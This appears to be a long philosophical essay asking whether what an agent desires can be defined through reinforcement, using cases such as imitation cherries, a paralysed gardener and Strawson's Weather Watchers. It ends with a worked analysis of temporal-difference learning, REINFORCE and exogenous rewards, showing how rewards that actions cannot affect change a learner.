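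This reply works only if the man has done something. Suppose he is completely paralysed, and a nurse feeds him on Monday and accidentally knocks him in the stomach on Tuesday. Both events end his hunger, and neither reinforces anything he did, because he did nothing. Yet he wanted the food and did not want the blow. If we consider only what actually happens to him, the one condition left is that the hunger goes away, and both events meet it. Whyte added the reinforcement condition to distinguish them. For the paralysed man, that distinction therefore depends on what the food and the blow *would* have reinforced if his own behaviour had led to them.

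### The cherries in the handbag

Whyte saw that his conditions could fail in both directions. In the handbag case from the opening section, a woman called Prema wants cherries and, thanks to somebody else, has them. She doesn't know this, so she keeps looking for cherries, and she is no more likely to repeat whatever she was doing when she got them.

In the opposite case, Prema wants real cherries and not imitations, perhaps because she thinks real ones are healthier. She orders what she takes to be real cherries but gets imitations that taste the same. After eating them, she stops wanting cherries and becomes more likely to order from the same seller. The imitations meet both of Whyte's conditions, but they are not what she wanted.

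The imitation cherries do not fit in the opening section's table of fulfilments, because they fulfil nothing. The handbag belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, where the agent neither caused the outcome nor noticed it. It is a poor test case because a change to the theory might solve only one of these two problems.

Whyte revised the definition to say that a basic desire is for what would end it and reinforce behaviour under *normal conditions*. He could not define normal conditions as those in which only the desired outcome has these effects, because he would first need to know what the desired outcome is. He also could not define them as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be common. In a town where every shop sells imitation cherries, Prema would nearly always mistake them for real ones, but she could still want real ones. Whyte's definition instead adds a third requirement, that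 the outcome would still end the desire and reinforce behaviour no matter how much the agent's perception improved.

This works well for the imitation cherries. If Prema's sense of taste were good enough, she would notice the difference and the imitations would no longer satisfy her, but real cherries would still satisfy her however sharp her senses became.

With better perception, Prema would also feel her handbag grow heavier and find the cherries. Her desire would go away, but whether any behaviour would grow stronger depends on details the story leaves out. If she had walked up to the stranger who gave her the cherries, her walk helped bring them about, and she might well approach him again the next time she wants some. Suppose instead that she was sitting on a bench and the stranger was determined to find her wherever she was. She sees him coming, watches him put the cherries in her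 bag and is delighted. Nothing she did made any difference, so the cherries have no behaviour to reinforce. She might start spending more time on the bench, as Skinner thought his pigeons kept circling, but Whyte's definition concerns behaviour that led to the outcome, and sitting there did not lead to the cherries.

Better eyesight thus moves a case from the right-hand column of the table to the left, but can't move one from the bottom row to the top. Shojaeenejad makes the same point with a harsher example. A person who wants cherries is paralysed, and some outside force puts cherries in her mouth, works her jaws and makes her swallow, all of which she notices. As he says, however much her senses improved, there would still be no behaviour of hers to reinforce.

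### Is improvement circular?

The repair may fail even for the cases it was meant to solve. Shojaeenejad reports an objection by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who argued in 2007 that nobody can decide what counts as an improvement in Prema's perception without assuming something about what she wants. A palate that tells real cherries from imitations is an improvement if she wants real cherries, but it might be a nuisance if she only wants the taste.

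Shojaeenejad thinks the charge is right but less obvious than Hattiangadi suggests. Whyte could define an improvement as the ability to tell more states of the world apart, whether or not the agent cares about the difference. That definition doesn't mention desires, but it counts far too many abilities as improvements. Prema's desire for cherries should not depend on what would satisfy her if she could distinguish microscopic events. To dismiss such abilities as irrelevant, one has to know already that her desire is for cherries.

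Better senses might also change her desires. Prema may now be happy with cherries of almost any acidity, but with a finer palate she might insist on one level, and most cherries would no longer satisfy her. That wouldn't show that she doesn't want most cherries now. But we would again have to know what her desires are to rule out the improvements that change them.

The same objection applies if we try to solve the problem of passive fulfilment in the same way, by asking what would reinforce the agent if her *powers of action* improved without limit. A gardener who could make rain would presumably do it again when it worked, but having that power might also change what she wants. She might lose interest in her flower beds, or come to want rain only on weekday nights. A woman who has been paralysed for years might want, above all, to see the neighbour's magnolia flower, but if she could suddenly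 walk, she might want to be almost anywhere except at her window. What she would learn to do then is doubtful evidence of what she wants now. Defenders of the disposition reading need to give the agent just enough power to act without changing her desires, and they need to say how much is enough without first identifying those desires.

### Wanting the taste of cherries

Shojaeenejad's own solution is to drop normal conditions and begin with simpler desires, which he calls immediate desires, such as a desire for a cherry-like *taste*. A desire to possess cherries, or to eat real ones, can seem fulfilled when it is not, because its effects depend on what the agent believes. But if Prema has the taste in her mouth, her desire for it is fulfilled, whether the taste came from a cherry or a laboratory, and even if she doesn't believe the desire is fulfilled. An infant with no beliefs about its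 own desires can want a taste, get it, stop wanting it and learn to do whatever produced it.

An adult can also be wrong about what she desires. A woman may think she craves only real cherries, then discover that imitations satisfy the craving just as well. On this theory, she has learned that at least part of what she wanted was the taste.

A closely related definition covers "sensory inclinations", which are urges, likes and dislikes directed at the agent's own states. Examples are the inclinations that come with itches, hunger, thirst and pain. Such an inclination is for an inner state E if E would end the inclination and reinforce the agent's disposition to act "in the way that led to E" when she next has it.

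Both definitions handle the imitation cherries. They also handle the unnoticed gift, since a bag of cherries on Prema's arm gives her no taste and so fulfils no immediate desire. But she could get the taste itself without doing anything to bring it about.

A man's back itches, then a cool breeze comes through the window and the itching stops. He has the inner state he was inclined towards, and his inclination goes away. But no act of his led to the relief, so the phrase "in the way that led to E" refers to nothing here. If he was humming at the time, the humming did not lead to it either. The definition works only if it concerns relief in general rather than this instance of it. If he had scratched and found that it worked, he would be more likely to scratch the next time. That is almost certainly true of him, because he has been scratching itches all his life.

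Suppose a nurse feeds soup to a paralysed man. He tastes it and his hunger fades, so the condition that the desire goes away is met without relying on belief. As with the breeze, he did nothing that led to the soup. It is harder to say what he would have done, because he cannot get soup in the ordinary ways. If he can still blink, we can imagine a nurse who brings another spoonful whenever he blinks, and we can reasonably expect him to blink more when hungry. This changes his situation only modestly and leaves his desires the same. If he cannot move any muscle, the imagined case has to change *him*, and moving from cherries to the taste of cherries does not make that easier.

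Shojaeenejad recognizes this difficulty and imagines a person who gets the cherry-like taste she wanted because something stimulates her brain at random, without her doing anything. He suggests that the fulfilled desire may still have a *propensity* to reinforce whatever leads to it, even though in this case she has done nothing for it to reinforce. If she could make the taste more likely by pressing a button, or by asking whoever was stimulating her brain, then getting the taste would make her more likely to press or ask again. His definition therefore requires only that the end of the desire *tends* to reinforce the agent's disposition to act in any way that brought it about. The definition of sensory inclinations has no such wording.

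The word "tends" helps because, without it, a requirement about *any* way of acting that led to the outcome would be trivially true whenever the agent did nothing. A punch in the stomach would then meet the requirement as easily as a bowl of soup, even though only the soup tends to reinforce. One can also test for this tendency in a healthy person by handing her the button.

Shojaeenejad expects that she would find herself pressing the button more often once it had produced the taste, even if she would bet money that pressing it does nothing. If he is right, the tendency belongs to a part of her that learns independently of her beliefs. That would be useful for a theory of basic desires, which must not presuppose beliefs. However, he says only that this seems likely and offers no experiment to support it. In the studies of free rewards described earlier, animals' behaviour often depended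 on whether their responses made any difference.

If a person could never press, ask or blink, her having this tendency would presumably consist in some fact about her brain, which is there whether or not she moves. But then the definition depends on the brain mechanism, and the behaviour it would strengthen is only evidence that the mechanism is present.

### From tastes to rain

The gardener wants rain as well as tastes and the end of itches, but neither Shojaeenejad's definition nor the one for sensory inclinations covers rain directly. Whyte planned to use basic desires to fix the content of some beliefs, and then use those beliefs to fix the content of the remaining desires.

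Chandler argued in 2006 that the plan cannot get started. Suppose we know that one of Prema's desires is for the taste of cherries, and we want to know the content of the belief that sends her to the fridge. On Whyte's theory, that content is whatever would make her action succeed in fulfilling any desire that the belief works together with. If the belief only ever works together with her desire for the taste, we can identify the belief, but we can't use it to identify any other desire. If it also works together with another desire, such as a desire to please a guest who likes cherries, we need to know what fulfils that other desire before we can identify the belief, but we had hoped to use the belief to find that out.

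Shojaeenejad's theory avoids this problem by proceeding in levels. He fixes the content of the simplest beliefs using only the actions they produce together with *immediate* desires. The state that sends Prema to the fridge is then a belief that something in the fridge has a cherry-like taste. A desire at the next level is for whatever it would make more likely in combination with these simple beliefs, if they were true. One example is a desire that there be a bottle of cherry-tasting juice in the fridge. Further levels follow in the same way.

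A drawback is that the simplest beliefs are coarse. They concern how things taste, look and feel to the agent, so they can't distinguish real cherries from perfect imitations. To want real cherries, an agent needs higher-level beliefs or desires about what *causes* her experiences. The retreat to tastes removes the imitation cherries as a counterexample, but the account of sensory inclinations leaves the question of how anyone comes to want real ones for later work.

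Chandler also doubts the principle that is supposed to supply the remaining desires. If a man's beliefs are true, his action may be certain to bring about what he wants, but it will also bring about many other things. When he walks to the shop for bread, he is certain to wear down his shoes, which he doesn't want to do, so the principle needs some way to distinguish what he wants from the side effects.

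If these problems can be solved, the gardener can desire rain without rain reinforcing anything. Her desire is for rain because of what it would lead her to do if she had suitable beliefs. For example, if she became convinced that washing her car brings rain, she would wash it, and if she were right, it would rain. She can have this disposition even though she has never held that belief and may never act on her desire. Reinforcement would then fix the objects of a few simple, basic desires, while the objects of desires about the weather would depend on the actions those desires would lead to.

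This treatment of rain is a version of the action-based theory and has the same difficulties. The stroke patient will not wash a car, whatever she believes about washing cars. Perhaps the stroke, like sleep, only blocks a disposition she still has. But if it destroyed the disposition, nothing is left to make her desire a desire for rain.

The daughter's position is worse because success semantics also explains beliefs by action. When she looks out of the window and sees that it is raining, the content of her belief depends on what it would lead her to do to satisfy her desires. If she isn't disposed to do anything, the theory implies that she neither wants rain nor believes that it is raining.

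## Creatures that want things but cannot act: the debate from 1994

Theories that explain desire by action can't easily allow that the gardener's daughter wants anything. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson argued against such theories by imagining creatures even less able to act than she is. His Weather Watchers are intelligent and live rooted to the ground. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, understand that they live in a world of objects in space, and care deeply about the local weather. But they can't behave in any way, so nobody else could observe any effect of their thoughts or feelings.

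In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), the philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker also mention that thoughts and images come to the Weather Watchers, who can't call one up or do anything else in their heads on purpose. The Weather Watchers also know that they can't change the weather.

Strawson's target was the action-based theory. In its more careful form, it holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the definition mentions belief. Without it, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to act in a way that brings stuttering about. Strawson's argument against the theory runs roughly as follows:

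1. There could be creatures like the Weather Watchers.
2. They would want the weather to be one way rather than another.
3. They would not be disposed to act in any way.
4. So a creature can want something without being disposed to act, and wanting is not a disposition to act.

A similar argument applies to the disposition reading:

1. There could be creatures like the Weather Watchers.
2. They would want the weather to be one way rather than another.
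3. On the disposition reading, a creature wants sunshine only if sunshine would strengthen its behaviour if its behaviour led to sunshine.
4. Nothing would strengthen the behaviour of a creature that can't behave.
5. So on the disposition reading the Weather Watchers want nothing, which contradicts premise 2.

Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have desires but no disposition to act. A critic can therefore accept that rooted creatures who watch the weather could exist and still deny that he has described them correctly. Döring and Eker think he is wrong on both points, and that the Weather Watchers have dispositions to act but no desires.

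### Dispositions that can never show

Defenders of the action-based theory already say that a sleeping or drugged person keeps her dispositions to act. Döring and Eker extend this to creatures that could never act. They hold that anyone who desires something is disposed, other things being equal, to act in ways she thinks will help bring it about, and that the ability to act is one of the things that must be equal. They count mental acts as acts, and consider this disposition necessary but not sufficient for desire.

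Döring and Eker's example is a Weather Watcher called Wendy, who longs for a snow shower and dislikes rain. They suppose that she could picture things at will. They think it is true that she would picture snow if she thought doing so would bring snow, but false that she would picture rain if she thought doing so would bring rain. Yet both claims depend on an impossible supposition, because Wendy cannot make herself picture anything.

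On David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's standard theory of such "if" statements, every statement that begins from an impossible supposition is trivially true. It would then be true that Wendy would picture snow, and also true that she would picture rain. Döring and Eker reject this result, as must anyone who wants to apply the disposition reading to Wendy. Otherwise, the claim that hail would strengthen her behaviour if her behaviour led to hail is just as true as the same claim about snow. Meehl's definitions had the same problem with creatures that have no learnable responses.

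Their judgement about Wendy is plausible, but mainly because we already know that she likes snow. Döring and Eker themselves say that her present likes and dislikes make one claim true and the other false. They can accept this because they say only that desires come with such dispositions. But if we want to *define* Wendy's goals by what would happen if she acted, we need a way to know what would happen before we know what her goals are.

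If Wendy believed that picturing snow brings snow, she would picture it the first time she had the chance, without any reinforcement. The disposition reading concerns whether the arrival of snow would make her picture it more readily the next time. Strawson's story doesn't settle this, because a creature could be clever enough to act on its beliefs but have no mechanism for learning from reward.

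None of this counts against unexercised dispositions in general. Ashwell (2014) also suggests that newer work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the objections to dispositional theories of desire.

### Giving the creature a body

A blunter reply to Strawson is that Wendy would act if she had a body to act with. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, reports that Strawson blocks this reply with the rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions cannot include turning it into an agent. Suppose a man is disposed to applaud at the end of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if somebody first arranged it into a copy of him, but it would be absurd to say the heap is disposed to applaud.

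This rule doesn't affect the gardener who has had a stroke. As Milligan says, a paralysed person is still an agent, and paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that don't lead to action. The daughter who has never moved is a harder case. But if she can turn her attention from the roses to the sky at will, she is already an agent in one sense, so curing her would not turn her into one. Wendy can't direct even her attention at will, so gaining just the power to picture things at will would make her an agent.

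Wendy may survive the change with her memories and her love of snow intact, but the definition also requires that what she would learn in her new body be evidence of what she wants now. What she would learn depends on which body we give her. If she had legs, she could walk into the mountains, and finding snow there might strengthen her habit of walking uphill. If she had only hands, nothing she did would bring snow to the spot where she is rooted, unless we also changed how the weather works. Being able to walk might also change what she wants, as it might for the paralysed woman at her window.

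Wendy's new body needs some mechanism by which outcomes strengthen behaviour. If she doesn't already have one, we have to invent it, and we could design it so that snow strengthens her behaviour or so that rain does. The result would then depend on our design and give no evidence about Wendy. This is a problem even for a defender who says that it doesn't matter which behaviour snow would strengthen, as long as it would strengthen whatever led to it.

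Perhaps Wendy doesn't need a new body, since images of snow come to her unbidden and a snow shower might make them come more often. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) describes Strawson's later view that relatively few mental events are actions even in us, because we don't intentionally control the results of our thinking, such as judgements and creative ideas. If Strawson is right, Wendy's mental life is more like ours than it first seems. A reinforcement theorist could then say that rewards strengthen mental events that nobody performs. But "behaviour" would then mean almost anything in a creature that can become more frequent, and it would no longer be clear why blushing or a faster heartbeat shouldn't count.

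### If only she believed it would help

Milligan thinks Strawson's rule is too lenient because it excludes only changes that create an agent. An ordinary man may wish that something had gone differently last year but do nothing about it, because he doesn't believe anyone can change the past. A defender of the action-based theory can say that he *would* act if he believed it would help. Milligan objects that this method lets one find a disposition to go with any desire, since there is always some condition, however outlandish, under which the person would act. The claim that every desire involves a disposition to act then becomes trivially true.

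Milligan illustrates the danger with Gandhi. If Gandhi had come to believe that serial murder was desirable and that the conditions were right for it, he would have tried it. But it would be absurd to conclude that he had a disposition to mass murder only slightly different from Jack the Ripper's. Milligan therefore adds a rule that the triggering conditions for a disposition can't include changes in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring a desired outcome about. Someone who would act only after such a change has at most a disposition to acquire the disposition to act.

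Milligan notes that some commentators on Strawson regard the distinction between having a disposition and being able to acquire one as a quibble, citing Michael Smith, a leading defender of the action-based theory. Milligan replies that the distinction matters in ethics, because we blame people for having murderous dispositions, whereas someone who could merely acquire one is at worst morally weak.

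The Gandhi example supports only half of Milligan's rule. Making Gandhi think that murder is desirable changes his character, but telling a thirsty man that there is a working tap in the next room changes only his information. He will go to the tap, and it seems perverse to deny that he was disposed to get water all along. The action-based theory mentions the agent's beliefs partly to cover people like him.

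The disposition reading of reinforcement is less vulnerable to Milligan's objection. To find out whether the healthy gardener wants rain, we can suppose that filling a kettle really does bring rain, leave her ignorant of this, and ask whether she would start filling more kettles. Her beliefs may change as she learns, but that would be part of the result, and the test doesn't require her to believe anything new at the start. The supposition is outlandish, but it changes only how kettles and clouds work and leaves the gardener as she is. We can't test Wendy this way, because we would have to change her before she could do anything to the kettle.

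### Wishing and wanting

Döring and Eker deny that Wendy desires snow because they accept another requirement. They say a person cannot desire something if she thinks that nothing she could do in any possible situation would help bring it about. She can only wish for it, as one can only wish that Mozart had lived into his late seventies. The Weather Watchers know they can't influence the weather, so Döring and Eker conclude that the Watchers have wishes about it rather than desires.

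Milligan agrees that some supposed desires are only idle fancies, but he doesn't think the inability to act on them makes them so. Bereaved people want someone back even though they know nothing can be done, and nobody would call that a whim. He calls such desires helpless. On his account, a desire is whimsical if the person sees no value in the thing itself and doesn't think she needs it for her life to go well.

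He argues that a desire about something trivial can be serious because it comes from concern for somebody else. Suppose a man's best friend, after years of work, claims that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is simply water. The man wants his friend to be right, so if he understands the theory, he also wants Torter to be water. He has no interest in Torter for its own sake. He can do nothing about its chemistry, and need not even feel frustrated by that. This seems to be a real case of wanting, and the man would probably be puzzled to hear that it was only a wish.

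Döring and Eker's requirement also gives odd results among the Weather Watchers. If Wendy were unsure whether picturing snow helps, she could desire snow. Once she decided that neither this nor anything else would help, her desire would become a wish, even if she longed for snow as much as before. A duller Weather Watcher who had never thought of acting would have no opinion about whether any act would help, so the requirement would not stop her from desiring snow.

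Döring and Eker take their requirement to imply that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case, because nothing she does could then help to bring it about. On this view, the gardener stops desiring wet beds as soon as she sees the rain soaking them. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) objects that her desire would then have to vanish and return from nowhere when the beds dried out. The post compares this to supposing that a magnetic field disappears when somebody breaks the compass and returns when they buy a new one. Döring and Eker can partly answer this, since they accept that a person can desire that a present state continue, so the gardener might still want her beds to stay wet.

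Calling Wendy's attitude a wish does little to help a reinforcement-based account, because a theory of goals should still explain why her wish is for snow and not for rain. Döring and Eker think that wishes involve inclinations to act just as desires do, so whether Wendy has a wish or a desire, there is still the question of how a creature that can't act comes to have such inclinations.

### Wants that exclude or require one's own doing

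Some desires seem to require that the agent not act. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls them "self-passive" and gives the example of wanting one's child to pass her exams on her own. If wanting this meant being disposed to do something about it, the parent would be disposed to frustrate the desire. Wall argues that a close look at what the person wants and what the action-based theory claims shows that such cases are not counterexamples to the theory.

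Döring and Eker explain how this could work for a woman who wants a committee to decide in her favour without her intervention. She will be disposed not to do things she would regard as interfering. She may also be disposed to ask a well-connected uncle not to make phone calls on her behalf if she hears that he is about to.

Holding back might count as behaviour that an outcome can strengthen. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, mentions a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. If she says nothing and the child apologises, she may be quicker to hold back next time. The disposition reading can then be applied to the committee too, as long as the woman wants only that it decide without her help. If she wants it to decide in her favour *whatever* she does, her silence can't bring that about. We also can't assume that rewards always strengthen holding back, since the pigeons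 that lost their grain by pecking mostly went on pecking. Wendy can't hold back at all, because there is no action she could have taken.

Other desires require the agent to act. Suppose one woman wants to be at the summit of a mountain and another wants to climb it, and a helicopter carries them both to the top. Only the first woman gets what she wanted, because nobody else can do the second woman's climbing for her. A desire to climb can be fulfilled only by climbing, so anyone who fulfils it has done something that the outcome could strengthen.

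What people say often leaves it unclear which kind of desire they have. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue that a person can want something even if some ways of its coming about would not satisfy their desire. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and truthfully says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she isn't disposed to drink it. Since people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that drinking spoiled milk would not satisfy hers.

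One might object that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but that a stronger desire not to be sick stops her. Something like this is true of Portia, who wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with the case of Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David* in view of her kitchen window. She wants someone to hide it by planting a tree behind her house before nightfall, but the only trees available are bonsais. Somebody offers to plant one at no cost or trouble to her, and she doesn't care whether they do. She is indifferent because a bonsai isn't what she wanted, not because a competing desire holds her back.

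We can use the same method on a woman who says she wants to be at the summit, by offering her a free helicopter ride. If she refuses because she is afraid of flying, she may be like Portia, and we have learned little. But if nothing about the ride bothers her and she still sees no point in it, she probably wanted to get there on foot.

Before asking how a theory explains passive fulfilment, we need to check that the desire was fulfilled. A stranger who plants a bonsai in Trina's yard has planted a tree, but not the kind she wanted. A flood that washes away the gardener's flower beds also wets them, but it doesn't do what she hoped the rain would do. With a healthy person, we can often decide such cases by asking what she would be disposed to bring about herself. Grant and Phillips-Brown say that their principle need not apply to agents incapable of action, such as the Weather Watchers, so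 we can't use it to decide whether a blizzard that buries Wendy would fulfil her longing for snow.

A gardener who wants wet flower beds will probably be delighted when it rains, and won't bother to water them herself. This counts against the view, which a reinforcement theorist might hold, that all goals are like climbing and nobody ever achieves one passively. If that were right, the rain should disappoint her, as a helicopter ride to the summit would disappoint a climber.

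### Feeling in place of action

The gardener's delight suggests another way to define what she wants, close to Strawson's own view that desire is tied more closely to pleasure and displeasure than to action. In a simple version of such a theory, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so and displeasure in its seeming not to be so. On this theory, Wendy desires snow because she would be pleased to see it falling, even if she has no body and has never learned anything.

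According to the encyclopedia, Strawson has two grounds for his view. One is that the Weather Watchers seem to have desires although they can only feel. The other is that he thinks only a conscious being can have states that are *about* something, as desires are, and pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. Strawson holds more generally that only beings capable of experience have mental properties. A machine without experience might sort circles from squares as well as we do, but on his definition this ability is not mental. He says he is expounding an intuition here, not offering an argument. Anyone who shares it will also deny that a learning signal could amount to a desire in a creature that feels nothing.

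Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but doubts that feeling is any more essential. We want many things without expecting pleasure from them. A man may take cold showers for his health and never enjoy them, and people want their children to do well after they themselves are dead. Strawson suggests that a reliable tendency to react with pleasure may be enough for desire. Roughley replies that we would then have to discover our wants by watching our own reactions, whereas we usually just know what we want. A person might also be disposed to enjoy a food she has never heard of, but that gives her no motive to eat it.

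Roughley then repeats Strawson's thought experiment with feeling removed as well. His Disaffected Weather Watchers get no pleasure from sunshine and no displeasure from rain, but they still set standards for the weather and note inwardly whether it meets them. Roughley considers this the core of wanting, an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that p". He treats motivation and pleasure as typical symptoms of this attitude. The one capacity the creatures can't lose is belief, since they need some idea of what it is for things to be the case.

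It is harder to be sure that the Disaffected Weather Watchers want anything. Roughley concedes that we perhaps wouldn't call what remains "wanting" in the everyday sense. But Strawson can't easily dismiss them as strange, since his own creatures are strange too. According to Roughley, Strawson offers only a "sense" that beings without feelings would have no desires.

We can also imagine a Weather Watcher that takes pleasure in sunshine but cannot learn from reward. If it still wanted the sun to shine, learning would be no more essential to desire than movement is. Schroeder accepts that a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel, but he must say that this Weather Watcher has no desires.

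## What learning algorithms do with a reward that actions cannot affect

Conversely, a Weather Watcher could have a mechanism that learns from reward but no way to act. A programmer can write such a learner in a few lines of code, and its equations show what an unearned reward changes. They also distinguish a change in how much reward the learner expects from a change in what it does, either of which can be called "being reinforced."

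### Learning to expect a reward

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, described procedures for predicting how an incompletely known system will behave. Conventional methods learn by comparing a prediction with the actual outcome, but Sutton's compare it with the next prediction, so they can start learning before the outcome arrives.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, the prediction is usually about future reward. The learner keeps a value V(s) for each situation s, which is its estimate of how much reward will follow. When s gives way to a new situation s′ and a reward r arrives, the learner revises its estimate:

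V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in square brackets is the learning signal. Unlike the subtraction in Pober's account, it also includes the reward the learner now expects to follow. It still has no term for an action.

Suppose a learner that cannot move hears a bell and then receives juice worth 1, nothing follows the juice, and α is 0.5. The bell's value starts at 0. On the first trial the signal is 1 − 0 = 1, so the value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the signal is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75, and on the third it rises to 0.875. If the juice fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the signal is −0.875 and the value falls to about 0.44.

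Value also spreads to earlier events. Suppose a light starts to come on before the bell after those three trials. No juice arrives between the light and the bell, but the bell now has a value of 0.875. If γ is 1, the light's value rises to about 0.44 the first time the bell follows it. Barto and colleagues (1990) used the same method as a model of Pavlovian conditioning and as a tool for engineering problems. If the brain of the gardener's daughter learns this way, she could come to value dark clouds because rain follows them, without ever having moved.

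This supports the signal reading, on which a goal is whatever sets off the learning signal, but it also shows that the reading must be stated more carefully. Once the bell's value has reached 1, the juice no longer produces any signal, while a bell that rings unexpectedly does. Taken literally, the reading implies that the juice has stopped being a goal and the bell has become one. A defender can reply that the reward term r determines the goal, not the whole bracket, and that juice contributes to r while the bell only predicts it.

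But nothing in the equation makes r a reward. If r is the number of millimetres of rain that fell in the last hour, the same rule produces a rain forecaster. Its signal is positive whenever more rain falls than it predicted, but it would be odd to conclude that the program wants rain. Sutton designed his procedures for prediction, and predicting something doesn't require caring about it. Anyone who defends the signal reading therefore has to explain what makes a predicted quantity a reward. The obvious answer is that rewards change what a learner does.

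### Changing what the learner does

The standard rule for that second change comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He showed that a class of algorithms, which he called REINFORCE, adjusts a network's weights along the gradient of expected reinforcement, the direction in which expected reward increases fastest. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, and let θ be the adjustable numbers that determine this probability. After the learner has taken action a and received reward R, a simple version of the rule is:

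θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

The last factor, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more probable. The learner compares the reward with a baseline b, which must not depend on the action. The action becomes more probable if the reward exceeds the baseline and less probable if it falls short.

Now suppose the reward is rain, which falls or doesn't fall regardless of what the learner does. Because R is independent of the action, the average change splits into two factors:

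average of (R − b)∇log π(a|s) = (average of R − b) × Σ π(a|s)∇log π(a|s)

The sum runs over all available actions. Since ∇log π is ∇π divided by π, each term is ∇π(a|s), and the sum is the gradient of the total probability of all the actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The average change in the policy is therefore zero too, however large the reward is and whatever the baseline.

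Individual updates can be nonzero even when their average is zero. Suppose a learner goes left or right with equal probability and always receives a reward of 1. Its only adjustable number is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of going left. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a baseline b of 0, going left gives a gradient of 0.5 and raises the logit by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while going right lowers it by 0.05.

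After one step to the left, the learner goes left with a probability of about 51.2 percent. Going left again would now add slightly less than 0.05 to the logit, and going right would subtract slightly more, so the average change is still zero. But chance steps accumulate, and after a hundred updates the logit will typically be about 0.5 from where it started, so the learner chooses one direction about 62 percent of the time. These preferences cancel out across many learners, but a single learner can acquire a habit from a reward that its actions did not affect. Skinner thought something similar had happened to his pigeons, and the same arithmetic matters for language models trained on random rewards.

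If the baseline is 1 instead of 0, R − b is always zero and the learner doesn't change. This works perfectly only because the reward never varies. Suppose rain is worth 2 and falls on a random half of days. With a baseline of 1, R − b is +1 on wet days and −1 on dry ones, and the learner drifts as before. A better baseline is the learner's value estimate for its present situation, because dark clouds will then raise the baseline before the rain arrives. A learner avoids picking up accidental habits from unearned rewards to the extent that it can predict them.

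The rule also connects two ideas about reinforcement that seemed to conflict in the animal experiments. Each update depends only on what happened just before the reward, as Skinner supposed. For two actions, however, the *average* change in the logit works out as:

α × π(left) × π(right) × (average reward after left − average reward after right)

If we replace "left" with pressing a lever and "right" with not pressing it, and the reward is one drop of water, the final bracket becomes P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response). This is the contingency Hammond controlled in his experiments with rats. When water is equally likely whether or not the rat presses, the bracket is zero and nothing sustains the pressing. If pressing also takes a little effort, the bracket is negative and the rat gradually stops pressing. The gardener who stops turning on her tap in a rainy month may be learning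 in the same way.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The proof above covers a single choice. Over a longer period, an action can also affect the agent's later situations, and so its later rewards. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) extended the result to sequences of choices because of a practical problem with mobile phone networks. A program adjusts the network's settings, and its reward falls when more users suffer from low bandwidth. But the number of users and their behaviour depend on news, special events and traffic accidents, so the program needs a great many trials to average out these influences and learn what its settings achieved.

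Their proof uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Dietterich and colleagues divide the state into an exogenous part x, such as the weather, and an endogenous part e, such as the condition of the garden. They then make two assumptions:

- P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a). The weather may affect the garden, but neither the garden nor the gardener affects the weather.
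- reward = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). One part of the reward depends only on the weather, and the agent simply adds it to the rest.

Given these assumptions, the value of acting as well as possible with h steps left also splits into two parts, V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h). With one step left this is easy to see, because the agent gets r_exo(x) whatever it does and only has to choose the action with the largest r_end. For longer periods, suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps left. Using average rewards, the value with h steps left is:

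r_exo(x) + max over a of { r_end(e, x, a) + γ × average of [V_exo(x′; h−1) + V_end(e′, x′; h−1)] }

The term V_exo(x′; h−1) depends only on tomorrow's weather, and today's action doesn't change the probabilities of that weather, so we can move the term outside the maximum. Together with r_exo(x), it forms V_exo(x; h). The maximum of the remaining terms is V_end(e, x; h). The agent's choice affects only these terms, so any policy that is best for the endogenous reward alone is also best for the whole reward.

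*Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), an extended paper by Trimponias and Dietterich, builds on the same decomposition. The exogenous part forms what they call a Markov reward process, a sequence of states and rewards with no actions, which is a fair description of a Weather Watcher's life.

For an engineer, exogenous reward is mostly noise. Dietterich and colleagues worked out when removing it should help a learner estimate how good a policy is. If B_exo and B_end are the total rewards from the two parts, removal reduces the variance when:

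Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end)

The condition holds whenever the two parts are unrelated, but it fails if they tend to move in opposite directions strongly enough to cancel much of each other's variation.

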